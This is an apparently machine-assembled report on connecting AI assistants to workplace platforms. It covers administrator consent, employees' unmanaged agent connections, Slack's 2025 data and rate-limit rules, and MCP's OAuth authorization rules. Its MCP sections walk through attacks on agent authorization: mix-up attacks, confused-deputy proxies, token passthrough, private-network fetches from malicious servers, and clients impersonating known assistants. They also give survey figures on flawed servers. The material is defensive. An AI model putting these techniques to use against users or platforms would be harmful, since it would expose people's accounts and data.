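The studies of consent fatigue tested users and programmers, so they don't show how carefully administrators read requests after they have seen many. Administrators probably know more and feel more responsible. But they also face colleagues who want an answer the same day, and approving a request ends their complaints faster than refusing it.

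Microsoft has responded by letting more people give approval. Under *AI Admin RBAC updates* (2026), AI Administrators in organizations that use Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, can grant consent for the whole organization. Application permissions for Microsoft Graph still need a more senior administrator. Microsoft presents the change as a way to remove bottlenecks. It probably will, but it also increases the number of people whose mistakes can affect the whole organization. A firm that doesn't want this has to remove the role from anyone who shouldn't have this power.

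Microsoft warns that restrictions on consent can burden support staff and lead people to use unmanaged accounts with outside applications. An employee who has to wait two weeks for approval to use an assistant can copy the supplier's messages into an assistant on a personal account in a minute, and the administrator won't see it.

### Connections outside the administrator's view

The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes several ways in which employees connect personal agents to company systems without filing a request. They differ in how much an administrator can find out:

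- **Ordinary consent.** If the platform still lets employees approve apps, the employee clicks "Allow" and the connection works. Google's administrators can find such an app in their list of accessed apps, typically a day or two later.
- **Saved passwords.** Some agents sign in through a browser with the employee's own password. To the platform, this looks like the employee.
- **Keys.** An employee can create an API key or a personal access token and paste it into an agent. These credentials often last a long time, and the identity provider takes no part in their use.
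- **Software on the laptop.** An agent such as OpenClaw, which runs on the employee's own machine, can reach whatever that machine can. It can read a downloaded contract without sending the platform any request at all.

EMA helps with ordinary consent because employees have less reason to make their own connection if an approved one already works. It may also reduce the use of keys. Before the database company Supabase (2026) adopted EMA, only an organization's owners could authorize its connection to Claude. Supabase's security chief says the alternative was to give everyone on the team personal access tokens. EMA can't detect a saved password or a program that reads local files, so a firm also needs controls on its computers.

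An employee can connect a genuine, well-known assistant without the organization noticing. Tech Newsday's *Non-admin consent in Entra ID opens door to email compromise* recounts a case from Red Canary, a security company. On 2 December 2025, an employee connected ChatGPT to an organization's Microsoft 365 and gave it continuing access to read the employee's mail. The app was OpenAI's, but investigators had to confirm this because the same pattern had appeared in attacks. Permission to read mail had been on Microsoft's administrators-only list since November, so the organization probably used a different consent policy or hadn't yet received the new default.

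Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic first offered the connector to enterprise customers and has since opened it to all plans, including the free one. The connector uses two applications registered in Entra. Approval in Entra applies to those applications, not to a Claude subscription, so a firm that approves them for its paid accounts may also let an employee connect a free personal account. The firm's contract with Anthropic and its settings in Claude wouldn't cover that account.

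There is much better evidence on how unmanaged connections arise than on how many there are. Okta writes that agents often connect "completely outside" the IT department's view, and The Hacker News says a personal agent is likely already in its readers' systems. Neither gives a count, and Okta sells products to address the problem. The survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite on shared API keys suggests that weakly managed access is common, but administrators may have set up many of those agents themselves. A firm can find some of its own unmanaged connections in its platforms' lists of connected apps, which include forgotten grants but not access through saved passwords.

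## Platform rules and the people who were never asked

Slack can refuse to let an assistant connect even if the purchasing employee wants it and the administrator has approved it. Slack decides which applications may use its interfaces, how fast they can read messages and what data their makers may keep. The manufacturer can't waive these rules, even for its own messages.

### From copying messages to searching them

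A company that offers AI search over Slack can build an index in advance, storing a searchable copy of a customer's messages on its own servers, or it can query Slack each time someone asks a question. Glean, which sells AI search across a company's applications, used an index.

Slack (2022) didn't forbid either method or mention AI training in its developer terms, though it already barred apps that copied or competed with its services. Slack (2024) updated its developer policy to explicitly ban training large language models (LLMs).

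Slack made the larger change on 29 May 2025, when its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced terms that took effect immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the terms prohibit bulk exports and lasting copies or indexes. Slack lets an app give search results to a model as context for an answer, but not train a model on them, so the article's claim that the terms prohibit using the data in LLMs is too broad.

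On the same day, Slack cut the rate at which some apps can read channels and threads. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits new "unlisted" apps, which companies sell outside Slack's Marketplace, to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. A customer's internal app can make at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages in each. Suppose the manufacturer's 300 public channels hold 2,000 messages each, or 600,000 in total. Leaving threads aside, copying them would take:

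- **Internal app:** 600,000 ÷ (50 × 1,000) = 12 minutes
- **New unlisted app:** 600,000 ÷ 15 = 40,000 minutes, or about 28 days

Slack left the limits unchanged for Marketplace apps and for unlisted apps that customers had already installed.

Slack offered search on demand in place of copying. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced the Real-time Search API, then in a closed test, and an MCP server. Slack planned to launch both widely that summer, but they didn't become generally available until February 2026, almost nine months after the restrictions began. Only Marketplace apps and customers' internal apps can use them.

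### What the assistant's maker has to accept

Slack's developer policy gives an assistant's maker "no independent rights" to customers' data. The policy bars the maker from selling the data, sharing it with third parties or requesting scopes the app doesn't need. If a user deletes the app, the maker has 14 business days to delete the associated data. The maker must also report a breach immediately to Slack and everyone affected.

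Slack also forbids developers to store or copy anything they retrieve through the search interface. This rule is hard to reconcile with an ordinary chat history. The director's remark about the bid is already in the employee's chat history, and the employee may want to reopen that chat next week. In October 2025, Slack added terms on temporary caching and legally required storage, but a saved chat fits neither description well.

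The policy's ban on sharing data with third parties "under any circumstances" raises a similar problem. Read literally, it would stop an assistant from putting a Slack message into a Canva presentation at an employee's request, although moving information between services is one of the main reasons to connect one.

Slack restricts customers' own software less than third-party software. Its October update clarified that the search interface's restrictions apply only to third parties, although National Law Review warned that companies would have to redesign internal LLMs built on Slack archives. But the developer policy's ban on LLM training covers any software that uses Slack's interfaces. The manufacturer could therefore probably keep an internal archive, but it might not be allowed to train a model on it.

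### Protecting customers or locking them in

Slack defends the rules by arguing that bulk copies expose sensitive conversations and undermine controls such as private-channel membership. If the purchasing employee leaves the deal channel in June, a live search stops returning the channel's messages because it checks membership when the request arrives. An index relies on its own record of channel membership, so the employee can still find the director's remark until that record is updated. An index may also keep deleted messages, and a thief who breaks into it gets the whole archive at once.

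Glean told its customers that the change was "hampering your ability to use your data", according to Reuters' *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports* (2025). It also objected that customers would be limited to the quality of Slack's own search. SearchUnify, another search company, warned its customers about the new limits and offered to switch off its Slack integration. FastForward's *Salesforce's Slack data ownership grab*, an investor's newsletter, treats this as a question of ownership and suggests that a company should be able to let Glean have its Slack data if it wants to.

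Slack's documentation supports the complaint about search quality. On plans without semantic search, the assistant gets keyword search, which leaves out presentations and images. A company with its own index could improve on this, but an outside assistant now has to work with whatever Slack returns.

The details of the rules also weaken the claim that they are only about safety:

- Slack restricted copying before most developers could use the replacement.
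- It exempted existing installations of unlisted apps, although an unvetted app that already reads a company's messages is at least as risky as a new one. Slack may have wanted to avoid breaking tools that customers relied on.
- Slack still permits bulk access through a separate interface for archiving and legal searches. If a vetted archiving company can hold a copy safely, a vetted search company presumably could too.
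- Salesforce has more freedom than its rivals. Slack (2026) allows it, in the customer terms, to train models for its own services on customer data, though Slack's *Privacy Principles* rule out training LLMs and other generative models.

But Slack still partners with the makers of several competing assistants, and it charges nothing for a Marketplace listing. In June 2026, it let Anthropic launch Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside Slack. Constantin (2026), in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*, reports that some staff saw Claude Tag as direct competition for Slackbot. Two months later, Slack added coding agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*).

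The storage ban protects customers, but it also keeps rivals dependent on Slack's search. If protection were the only aim, Slack could have let administrators approve an index from a vetted company and required that company to keep it current with permission changes and deletions. Slack doesn't give customers that choice, which is the critics' strongest evidence. Since rival assistants do operate in Slack, its aim seems to be to control how they get the data rather than to keep them out.

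### What other platforms have done since

SAP, whose software runs many companies' finances and supply chains, went further. Huxiu's *国外老牌软件开始收过路费* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that in April 2026 SAP stopped outside agents from calling its interfaces except through its own assistant, Joule. A security update in June blocked calls that broke the rule. Two months before the policy, only 3% of German-speaking SAP customers in a survey were using SAP's own AI in live operations. SAP disputed the sample size, but the timing somewhat supports the suspicion that SAP wanted to help Joule.

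Google announced its rule in November 2026. According to Smith's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026), an AI agent that uses Gmail, Drive or other Workspace services must go through Google's MCP servers from 1 February 2027. Smith found that when the servers became generally available, the Gmail server could draft a message but not send it, because the sending tools required "partner access". Without that access, an assistant could not send mail through the server even if both the employee and the administrator agreed to it.

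From April 2027, Google will also charge heavy users. *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) gives prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, with a free tier of up to 5,000 requests a day for each project and app. If each of the manufacturer's 400 employees caused 20 requests a day through the firm's own Google project, the 8,000 requests would cost at most $4 a day. For a firm of this size, the price matters much less than which tools Google chooses to offer.

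Google says the policy is meant to protect user data and prevent automated misuse, and the confirmation prompts in its MCP servers fit that explanation. Google also says its own agents must follow the same rules. Critics quoted by Parekh doubt that this will last, and one expects Google to use the servers to limit what outside agents can do.

Salesforce has also moved towards charging fees. In October 2026, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step towards charging for each use. Some customers' representatives asked why customers should pay both Anthropic and Salesforce, according to The Information's *How Salesforce's Claude 'Tax' Backfired With Customers*. These reports show that a platform that controls access can later charge for it, but they concern Salesforce's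 apps in general and don't show that Slack's 2025 rules were a plan to collect fees.

### Limits that Slack enforces and promises that the maker keeps

Slack can enforce some of its rules by refusing a request, but it has to rely on the assistant's maker to follow the rules about what happens to data after it leaves Slack's servers.

| Rule | How it works | If the maker ignores it |
|---|---|---|
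| No private channels without the scope | Slack checks the token | The request fails |
| One request a minute for new unlisted apps | Slack counts requests | Slack refuses the extra ones |
| No lasting copies | The maker promises | Neither Slack nor the customer may notice |
| No LLM training | The maker promises | Neither Slack nor the customer may notice |
| Deletion within 14 business days | The maker promises | Neither Slack nor the customer may notice |

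The well-known assistants that the manufacturer is most likely to connect come through the Marketplace, so the 2025 cut in rate limits doesn't slow them down. If such an assistant has permission to read channel histories, the ban on lasting copies depends almost entirely on its maker's promise to follow it.

Even the boundary between internal and unlisted apps depends partly on trust. MintMCP's *Set up the Slack MCP server* gives customers a one-click link that creates an app in their own workspace, with the scopes already filled in, for use with MintMCP's service. Slack's server accepts internal apps, but Slack's terms require companies to use the Marketplace if they sell a product that customers connect through a ready-made "custom" app. It isn't clear whether such a setup counts as internal or unlisted, and a valid token wouldn't settle the question.

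Slack can audit an app and demand proof that its developer follows the policy. If it finds a violation, it can revoke the app's tokens or remove the app from the Marketplace. Slack promises in its Marketplace agreement to keep security reviews confidential, so a customer can't simply ask to see the results. A Marketplace listing is evidence that Slack reviewed the app, but the customer can't find out what Slack learned about storage. The 2022 terms gave rights only to Slack and the developer, so a customer couldn't have enforced them.

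The manufacturer needs its own contract with the assistant's maker. The contract should state how long the maker keeps retrieved text, including text in saved chats, backups and logs, and whether the maker can use it for training. It should also entitle the manufacturer to an independent auditor's report and written confirmation of deletion.

The firm can also run a small test. An employee posts a harmless made-up phrase in a test channel, asks the assistant to find it, then deletes the message and the chat and disconnects Slack. Once the promised deletion period has passed, the employee asks about the phrase in a new chat. If the assistant can still produce the phrase, the maker has kept a copy. If it can't, the firm has learned very little, because a copy in a log or a training set might never appear in an answer.

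### Colleagues in a direct message

Suppose an engineer who has never connected an assistant sends the purchasing employee a direct message saying that some drawings will be late because of a medical appointment. If the employee has granted the assistant the direct-message scope, it can find the message when someone asks why the drawings are late. Slack requires permission from an administrator and from the person whose account the assistant uses, but not from the engineer.

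Refusing to connect an assistant therefore gives the engineer little protection. If half of the staff grant the direct-message scope, and those people are spread evenly through the firm, the share of one-to-one conversations that an assistant can read is:

1 − 0.5² = 0.75

Only a quarter of the conversations are between two people who both kept the assistant out.

An assistant can retrieve a message while looking for something else, without the sender or recipient noticing. A person who forwards a message has read it and chosen to share it. This difference weakens the usual answer that anyone who receives a message can already repeat it. The purchasing employee could indeed have copied the engineer's words into an email, and the engineer knew that when writing them.

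Slack's developer policy appears to protect the engineer more than its consent process does. It forbids collecting data without "proper consent", and its definition of a user includes "anyone whose Data is exposed to or used by the Application", which covers the engineer. In practice, Slack seems to accept the employer's approval as consent for its staff. This is reasonable for work messages, which the employer is responsible for, but less so for a remark about somebody's health. The policy also forbids developers from ignoring a user's request for deletion. The engineer could try to rely on that, but would first have to know that a colleague's assistant had read the message.

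The firm could tell its staff which assistants it has connected and what they can search. Leaving out the direct-message scopes would protect the engineer better, since it doesn't depend on everyone remembering a notice. The assistant would probably be only slightly less useful, because answers that several people need are more likely to be in channels.

### The supplier in the shared channel

The supplier's account manager, who offered the delivery date of 14 March, doesn't work for the manufacturer. The manufacturer's policies and staff notices don't apply to the supplier's employees, and the manufacturer's administrator has no authority to agree on their behalf.

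Slack calls a channel shared between organizations a Slack Connect channel. According to its search documentation, "The API will retrieve results from Slack Connect channels." The documentation describes no step at which the other organization agrees. Access depends on the workspace where an administrator has installed the app, so the manufacturer's approval appears to be enough, even if the supplier has banned the same assistant from its own workspace.

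Slack limits searches that someone starts inside a shared channel, so the supplier's staff can't see the manufacturer's internal messages in an answer. This limit doesn't protect the supplier when the purchasing employee searches from the assistant's own app.

The manufacturer has the same problem, because its engineers also write in the shared channel and someone at the supplier may have connected an assistant. Even if the manufacturer's administrator blocks every outside assistant, the engineers' messages could still go to a company the manufacturer has never reviewed, so the more permissive organization in effect sets the rule for both.

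Neither company can fix this with its own Slack settings unless it stops sharing the channel. They can agree in their supply contract which assistants may read the channel, how long the assistants' makers may keep the text, and who must tell whom about a breach. That agreement would be another promise, but the supplier would be a party to it. Until they have one, staff at both companies would be wise to keep prices and unreleased designs out of the channel.

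## Tying a token to one client and one server

Slack's rules on scopes and request rates work only if Slack can identify the application making a request. The administrator's approval depends on this too, because it covers one named assistant and offers little protection if another program can impersonate that assistant or use its token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses both problems with authorization rules for remote servers. These rules are meant to ensure that only the client the employee approved receives a token, and that the token works at only one server.

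### How the rules grew

The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, required no authorization for remote servers, since MCP began as a way to connect local tools. Zhou and colleagues trace the next three revisions. In March 2025 the maintainers adopted OAuth 2.1, a draft that updates OAuth 2.0, and a one-time proof key called PKCE. In June 2025 they required each MCP server to publish the name of its authorization server, and each client to name the MCP server it wanted a token for. In November 2025 they began to prefer clients that publish their details on the web over clients that register on the spot. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), since July 2026 a client has to check which authorization server sent it a response and keep each authorization server's credentials separate, and new software should no longer rely on registering on the spot. Tabata (2026)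 points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth developers had known all of these ideas for years.

Authorization remains optional in MCP, even for remote servers, so the 40.55% of servers that Zhou and colleagues found without authentication did not break the protocol's rules. A new revision also protects users only after clients and servers adopt it. On the day of the July release, Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products.

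### From the first refusal to the token

Suppose the purchasing employee wants to connect the assistant to the firm's project tracker. The tracker has its own MCP server, and its maker has never dealt with the assistant's maker. Under the July 2026 rules, the connection goes like this:

1. **Refusal.** The assistant calls the tracker's MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to a metadata document.
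2. **Server metadata.** The document names the authorization server that issues tokens for the tracker. The assistant fetches that server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for sign-in and for tokens.
3. **Client registration.** The authorization server learns the assistant's name and its return addresses, which are the places where it can receive a code. OAuth calls these redirect URIs.
4. **Preparation.** The assistant creates a one-time secret and records which authorization server it is about to use.
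5. **Consent.** The assistant opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, with a request that names the tracker as the target. The employee signs in and accepts.
6. **Return.** The authorization server sends the browser back with a code and, if it follows the latest advice, its own identifier. The assistant compares this identifier with the one it recorded.
7. **Exchange.** The assistant sends the code, the secret and the tracker's address to the authorization server, which issues an access token.
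8. **Use.** The assistant attaches the token to every request. The tracker's MCP server checks each time that it is the token's intended recipient.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization replaces the browser steps with a signed assertion from the firm's identity provider. Without it, the connection relies on six checks:

| Check | Who makes it | What it ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Server metadata | Client | The MCP server and the authorization server that issues its tokens |
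| Client registration | Authorization server | The client's identity and its return addresses |
| PKCE | Authorization server | The request for consent and the later exchange of the code |
| Target resource | Authorization server | The token and one MCP server |
| Issuer validation | Client | The code and the authorization server that sent it |
| Audience check | MCP server | The token it receives and itself |

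### Finding the authorization server

A programmer who writes a calendar app for Slack can put the address of Slack's authorization server into the program. An assistant that can connect to any MCP server has to get this address from each server, which may be run by an unfamiliar company.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the assistant to check that the identifier in an authorization server's metadata document is identical to the one the assistant used to find the document. If an attacker's website offers a document that claims to describe an honest company's authorization server, the assistant must reject it.

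This check can't establish that the MCP server is trustworthy. A malicious server can name an authorization server run by its own operator, and both documents will pass the check, so the employee can connect to the wrong company without any protocol error. Having an administrator review each server before staff can connect to it is a better defense against this than anything in the protocol.

Asking the server for addresses also creates a risk for the assistant's maker. The assistant fetches whatever addresses the metadata contains, and Claude does so from Anthropic's cloud. A malicious MCP server could list an address inside the maker's private network, which outsiders can't normally reach. An assistant that fetches it without checking could expose internal services or even the maker's cloud credentials. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients require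 encrypted connections, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to redirects.

### The one-time proof key

The authorization code passes through the employee's browser, where other software might intercept it. In older OAuth connections, the client proved its identity with a permanent secret when it exchanged the code. That works for a program on a well-guarded server but not for one on 400 laptops, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract the secret.

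Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) gives the client a new secret for each connection. The client generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes a challenge from it:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

The client computes the challenge by applying SHA-256 to a secret called the verifier. SHA-256 is a standard function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The client sends only the challenge with the request for consent, and the authorization server stores it with the code. When the client exchanges the code for a token, it also sends the verifier. The server applies SHA-256 to the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the stored challenge.

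Someone who intercepts the code therefore can't use it without the verifier. Seeing the challenge doesn't help, because a verifier with 256 random bits has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, which is far too many to try.

OAuth also has a "plain" version of PKCE, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who sees the request has the secret. MCP clients must use the SHA-256 version if they can. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires them to refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE. However, a server can list PKCE and still accept requests that leave it out, and an honest client has no reason to notice.

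PKCE ensures that the program that made the request is the one that gets the token, but it also doesn't establish who started the connection. If the employee accepts a request from a malicious client, that client gets the token even when PKCE works correctly. The registration record and the consent screen have to prevent that.

### Naming the target and checking the audience

One authorization server may issue tokens for many MCP servers. If a token for one server worked at all of them, the operator of a small planning tool could take the tokens its users send and try them at the company's file store.

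To prevent this, the client has to name the MCP server it will use, both when it asks for consent and when it exchanges the code. It gives the server's full web address, which OAuth calls a resource indicator, and makes it as specific as it can. If the tracker's maker runs one MCP server for tasks and another for billing on the same domain, the address should include the part that distinguishes them. The authorization server can then write that address into the token's "aud" (audience) claim, so that the tasks server can accept the token and the billing server can refuse it.

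Tying a token to one server depends on the authorization server, which may not support resource indicators. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to send the MCP server's address anyway, and it requires MCP servers to reject any token unless they can confirm, through the "aud" claim or some other check, that they are its intended recipient. The final responsibility therefore falls on the MCP server, the only party certain to see the token before any data leaves.

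Suppose the employee has connected eight services and a thief gets the token for one. The audience check limits the thief to that one service; without it, the thief might be able to use all eight.

The audience check limits where the token works but not who can use it. PKCE and registration tie the code to the right client, but the resulting access token is normally a bearer token, which any holder can use. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) would close this gap by having the client sign each request with a private key, so that a stolen token would be useless without the key. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap*, from August 2026, lists finishing DPoP and getting developers to adopt it as work for the coming months.

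### Checking who sent the code

Most applications deal with one or two authorization servers, but an assistant may deal with hundreds, and an attacker needs to run only one of them.

In a mix-up attack, an attacker tricks the client into confusing the attacker's authorization server with an honest one. The client then receives a code from the honest server and sends it to the attacker. PKCE doesn't protect against this, because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

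Issuer validation fixes the confusion. The authorization server includes its own identifier, the issuer, when it sends the code, and the client compares this with the identifier it recorded before it opened the browser. The comparison must be exact, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. If the two differ, the client must not send the code anywhere or display an error message from the response, since the attacker may have written that message.

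Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client rejects a response that contains no issuer if the authorization server has advertised that it always includes one. Otherwise the client accepts the response, so older authorization servers keep working, but codes from them remain vulnerable to a mix-up. The maintainers expect to make the issuer mandatory in a later revision.

The July rules close a similar gap in how the client handles its own credentials. An MCP server can switch to a new authorization server at any time, and an assistant that presented its old credentials there would reveal them to whoever runs the new server. The assistant must now store credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and register again after a switch.

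### The confused deputy

All of these checks depend on the authorization server being able to identify the client making the request. It can't do this when another company's server is between it and the client.

Norm Hardy named the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory contained the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

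A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. In Hardy's account, a compiler had authority from both its operator and its user, and it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. The compiler worked as its programmers intended, and each permission was reasonable on its own.

In MCP, the deputy can be a proxy server, which connects many assistants to another company's service. Suppose a small software company runs such a proxy for the manufacturer's project tracker. MCP's security guidance lists four conditions that together make it vulnerable:

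- The proxy uses one fixed client identity with the tracker, whichever assistant is asking.
- Any new client can register with the proxy on the spot.
- The tracker's authorization server remembers that the employee has accepted the proxy.
- The proxy doesn't ask the employee to approve each new client.

The employee connects an approved assistant through the proxy and accepts the tracker's consent screen. If an unknown client later uses the same proxy, the tracker skips the screen because it can identify only the proxy, which the employee has already accepted. The unknown client can then get the employee's access to the tracker without the employee's approval.

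The missing check is a separate consent for each client. The proxy has to keep a record of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the tracker. If the user has not yet approved the client, the proxy has to show its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes it wants and the address that will receive the result. If the proxy stores the approval in the browser, it must record which client the user approved, not just that the user has consented.

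Removing any of the four conditions would also prevent the attack, but the alternatives are less satisfactory. The tracker could show its consent screen every time, but this would annoy employees and the screen would still name only the proxy. The proxy could stop accepting new clients on the spot, which would be safer but shut out the assistants it was built to serve. Only the proxy knows both the employee and the client, so it makes sense to give it the duty.

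Asking employees to consent to each client separately still leaves the problem of consent fatigue. An employee who has just clicked a link and sees a familiar product name may well approve the new client. A company would do better to protect its data with a proxy that accepts only clients an administrator has approved.

This version of the attack doesn't arise when an assistant connects directly to Slack's own MCP server, because there is no proxy and no client that registers on the spot. If the manufacturer buys a connection from an intermediary, it needs to ask about this attack.

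### Why a server must not forward the token

The MCP rules also limit how a proxy can get data from the tracker. An MCP server may accept only tokens issued for itself, and to reach another service it must become that service's client and get a separate token. The rules forbid the simplest design, which is to forward the assistant's token to the tracker. This is known as token passthrough.

Forwarding defeats the audience check, because it works only if two services accept the same token. In the manufacturer's case, this would cause several problems:

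- **Theft.** Someone who breaks into the proxy or the tracker gets a token that works at both.
- **Evasion.** If the proxy limits how many records a client can read, the client can take the same token directly to the tracker and avoid the limit.
- **Records.** The tracker's log may attribute the proxy's requests to someone else, which makes an investigation harder.
- **Misplaced trust.** The tracker may assume that the proxy has checked the token, while the proxy leaves the check to the tracker.

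A developer could reply that forwarding is safer in one respect, because a proxy that forwards tokens doesn't have to store any. A proxy that gets its own tokens may hold long-lived tokens to the tracker for all 400 employees, and a thief who broke into it would get them all.

This is a fair objection to storing tokens, but it doesn't justify forwarding them. With token exchange, the proxy can trade the token it receives for a short-lived one that works only at the tracker and still identifies the employee. The proxy then doesn't need to store tokens permanently, and each service can check that its token was meant for it. However, the authorization servers have to support the exchange, and many developers will find that arranging one takes weeks, while forwarding the original token takes an afternoon. A flat ban on forwarding is therefore probably sensible, because forwarding works well enough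 in a demonstration that nobody would go back to fix it.

### Three ways to identify a client

MCP offers clients three ways to identify themselves to an authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* gives the order in which a client should try them:

| | How it works | What the platform can rely on | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The assistant's maker or the customer registers the client beforehand | Whatever the platform checked at registration | First, if available |
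| Published client metadata | The client's identifier is the web address of a document that describes it | The owner of that web domain published the details | Second |
| Open registration | The client sends its details and gets an identifier on the spot | Nothing beyond the client's own claims | Only as a fallback |

Open registration, formally Dynamic Client Registration, lets a client connect to a server without any prior arrangement. *Client ID Metadata Document*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, illustrates the need with an app for WordPress sites. Many people run their own site, and the app's developer has no central place to register with all of them. MCP clients that connect to arbitrary servers have the same problem.

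Open registration lets a malicious client sign up under the name of a well-known assistant, with a return address the attacker controls, and the consent screen will display the familiar name. The 2017 "Google Docs" attack also relied on a borrowed name.

Open registration also creates many redundant client records. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* says that servers have to maintain databases that can grow without limit, decide when entries expire and trust whatever clients claim about themselves. If each of the manufacturer's 400 employees installed the same two AI programs and each installation registered separately, the server would store 800 client records for two products.

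Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed published client metadata for MCP as a way to handle strangers without these problems. The assistant's maker puts a short document on its website, for example:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]
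}
```

The assistant uses the document's address as its identifier. The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the "client_id" matches the address exactly, and sends codes only to the return addresses it lists. An impostor can copy the name but can't add a return address without control of the maker's website. Two documents replace the 800 client records.

A famous name in the document doesn't prove who runs the client, because anyone can buy a domain and publish a document there. The authorization server should therefore either show the domain to the employee or accept only domains it trusts. The method is also weaker for programs that run on the employee's own computer. Their return address is "localhost", which means the same machine, and another program on that machine could use it. MCP requires the authorization server to display the return address's hostname and recommends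 an extra warning for localhost addresses. A cloud assistant can avoid the problem by also proving its identity with a private key, which the rules allow but don't require.

The authorization server also takes a risk, because it has to fetch a document from an address that an unknown client supplied, so it needs the same protection against private network addresses as the assistant does. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is still an IETF draft, with its latest version published on 6 July.

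Slack accepts only applications registered in advance, which makes the manufacturer's approval much easier to enforce. With open registration, an administrator may block one identifier only for the same program to register again soon under a new one. Published metadata makes enforcement nearly as easy as Slack's approach does, because the document's address stays the same for every employee.

Slack's requirement also keeps out harmless newcomers. A developer with a new assistant has to pass a review whose criteria Slack sets, or persuade each customer to create an application for the assistant. That seems reasonable for a platform full of confidential messages, but less so for a public weather service, where a stranger can't do much harm. Published metadata suits the many services between these extremes, provided somebody decides which domains to trust.

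The maintainers have deprecated open registration, but their policy keeps it in the protocol for at least twelve months, until July 2027 at the earliest. Authorization servers may support it for much longer.

### What researchers found on real servers

Zhou and colleagues tested how well MCP servers carry out these checks. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised open registration. The researchers tested only servers from this last group, because they would have had to register by hand with each of the others.

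They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication after all, and seven that behaved abnormally. They couldn't test another 573, which left 119 servers. Of those 573, 316 were behind strict enterprise access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 didn't actually offer open registration.

All 119 had at least one flaw, and the researchers count 325 flaws in total:

| Missing or weak check | Servers | Share |
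|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Server doesn't insist on PKCE or allows the plain version | 81 | 68.1% |
| Consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 | 60.5% |
| Return address doesn't have to match the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Server accepts client identifiers that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Server requires PKCE from clients but doesn't use it with the service behind it | 12 | 10.1% |
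| Server doesn't protect its note of where to send the code | 7 | 5.9% |
| Codes work more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| Value that links the browser's return to the original request is missing or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

The researchers' software raised 379 alerts. They checked each one by hand and threw out 54, leaving 325. The rows add up to 335, but the difference is too small to affect the overall findings.

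Of the 119 servers, 81 used delegated connections, in which the MCP server is also a client of another service, as in the project tracker example. Eighteen servers had flaws specific to this arrangement. On one server that managed databases, an attacker could alter the record of where to send the code, which put users' accounts at risk. The researchers recommend keeping such records on the server, where a client can't change them.

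The work led to nine entries in the CVE register. One is for the customer-records server, which had no authentication and wasn't among the 119. Seven are for registration that accepted any return address. The researchers give the example of a server that lets coding tools read a company's error reports. An attacker could have taken over the session of a user who approved a deceptive request. The researchers recommend that such servers accept only approved kinds of return address, or switch to published client metadata.

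The remaining entry, the closest to workspace data, concerns a server through which AI tools could read, change and delete a user's documents and projects. The server didn't require PKCE or a return address that matched the registered one. A user who followed a malicious link and approved the request could have lost control of the account. Requiring return addresses to match exactly is the more important repair, because it stops the code from reaching a stranger.

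### How far the results reach

The 100% figure is hard to generalize from because the 119 servers are only about 5% of those that used OAuth. All of them also had open registration, and the most common flaw can't occur without it. Accepting any return address may not be a mistake in the ordinary sense, since a server that accepts unknown clients will receive return addresses it has never seen. A strict list of permitted addresses would defeat much of the purpose of open registration. The result therefore partly reflects a problem with open registration itself, which supports the maintainers' decision to deprecate it.

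At least 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) didn't enforce PKCE properly or didn't show the return address on the consent page. Neither problem depends on open registration, and both are straightforward to fix. They can also make each other worse, because the user can't see where the authorization code is going and the server doesn't check who redeems it.

The 316 servers behind enterprise controls matter most for a firm like the manufacturer, since they are probably the better-run ones. If every one of them had turned out to be flawless, the share with a flaw would have been:

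119 ÷ (119 + 316) ≈ 27%

That assumption is extreme, and the true share for the combined group is probably much higher. But it shows how much the headline figure depends on servers the researchers couldn't test. The search engines they used also miss many servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks, where large companies tend to put theirs. Slack's server couldn't have been in the sample in any case, because it doesn't offer open registration.

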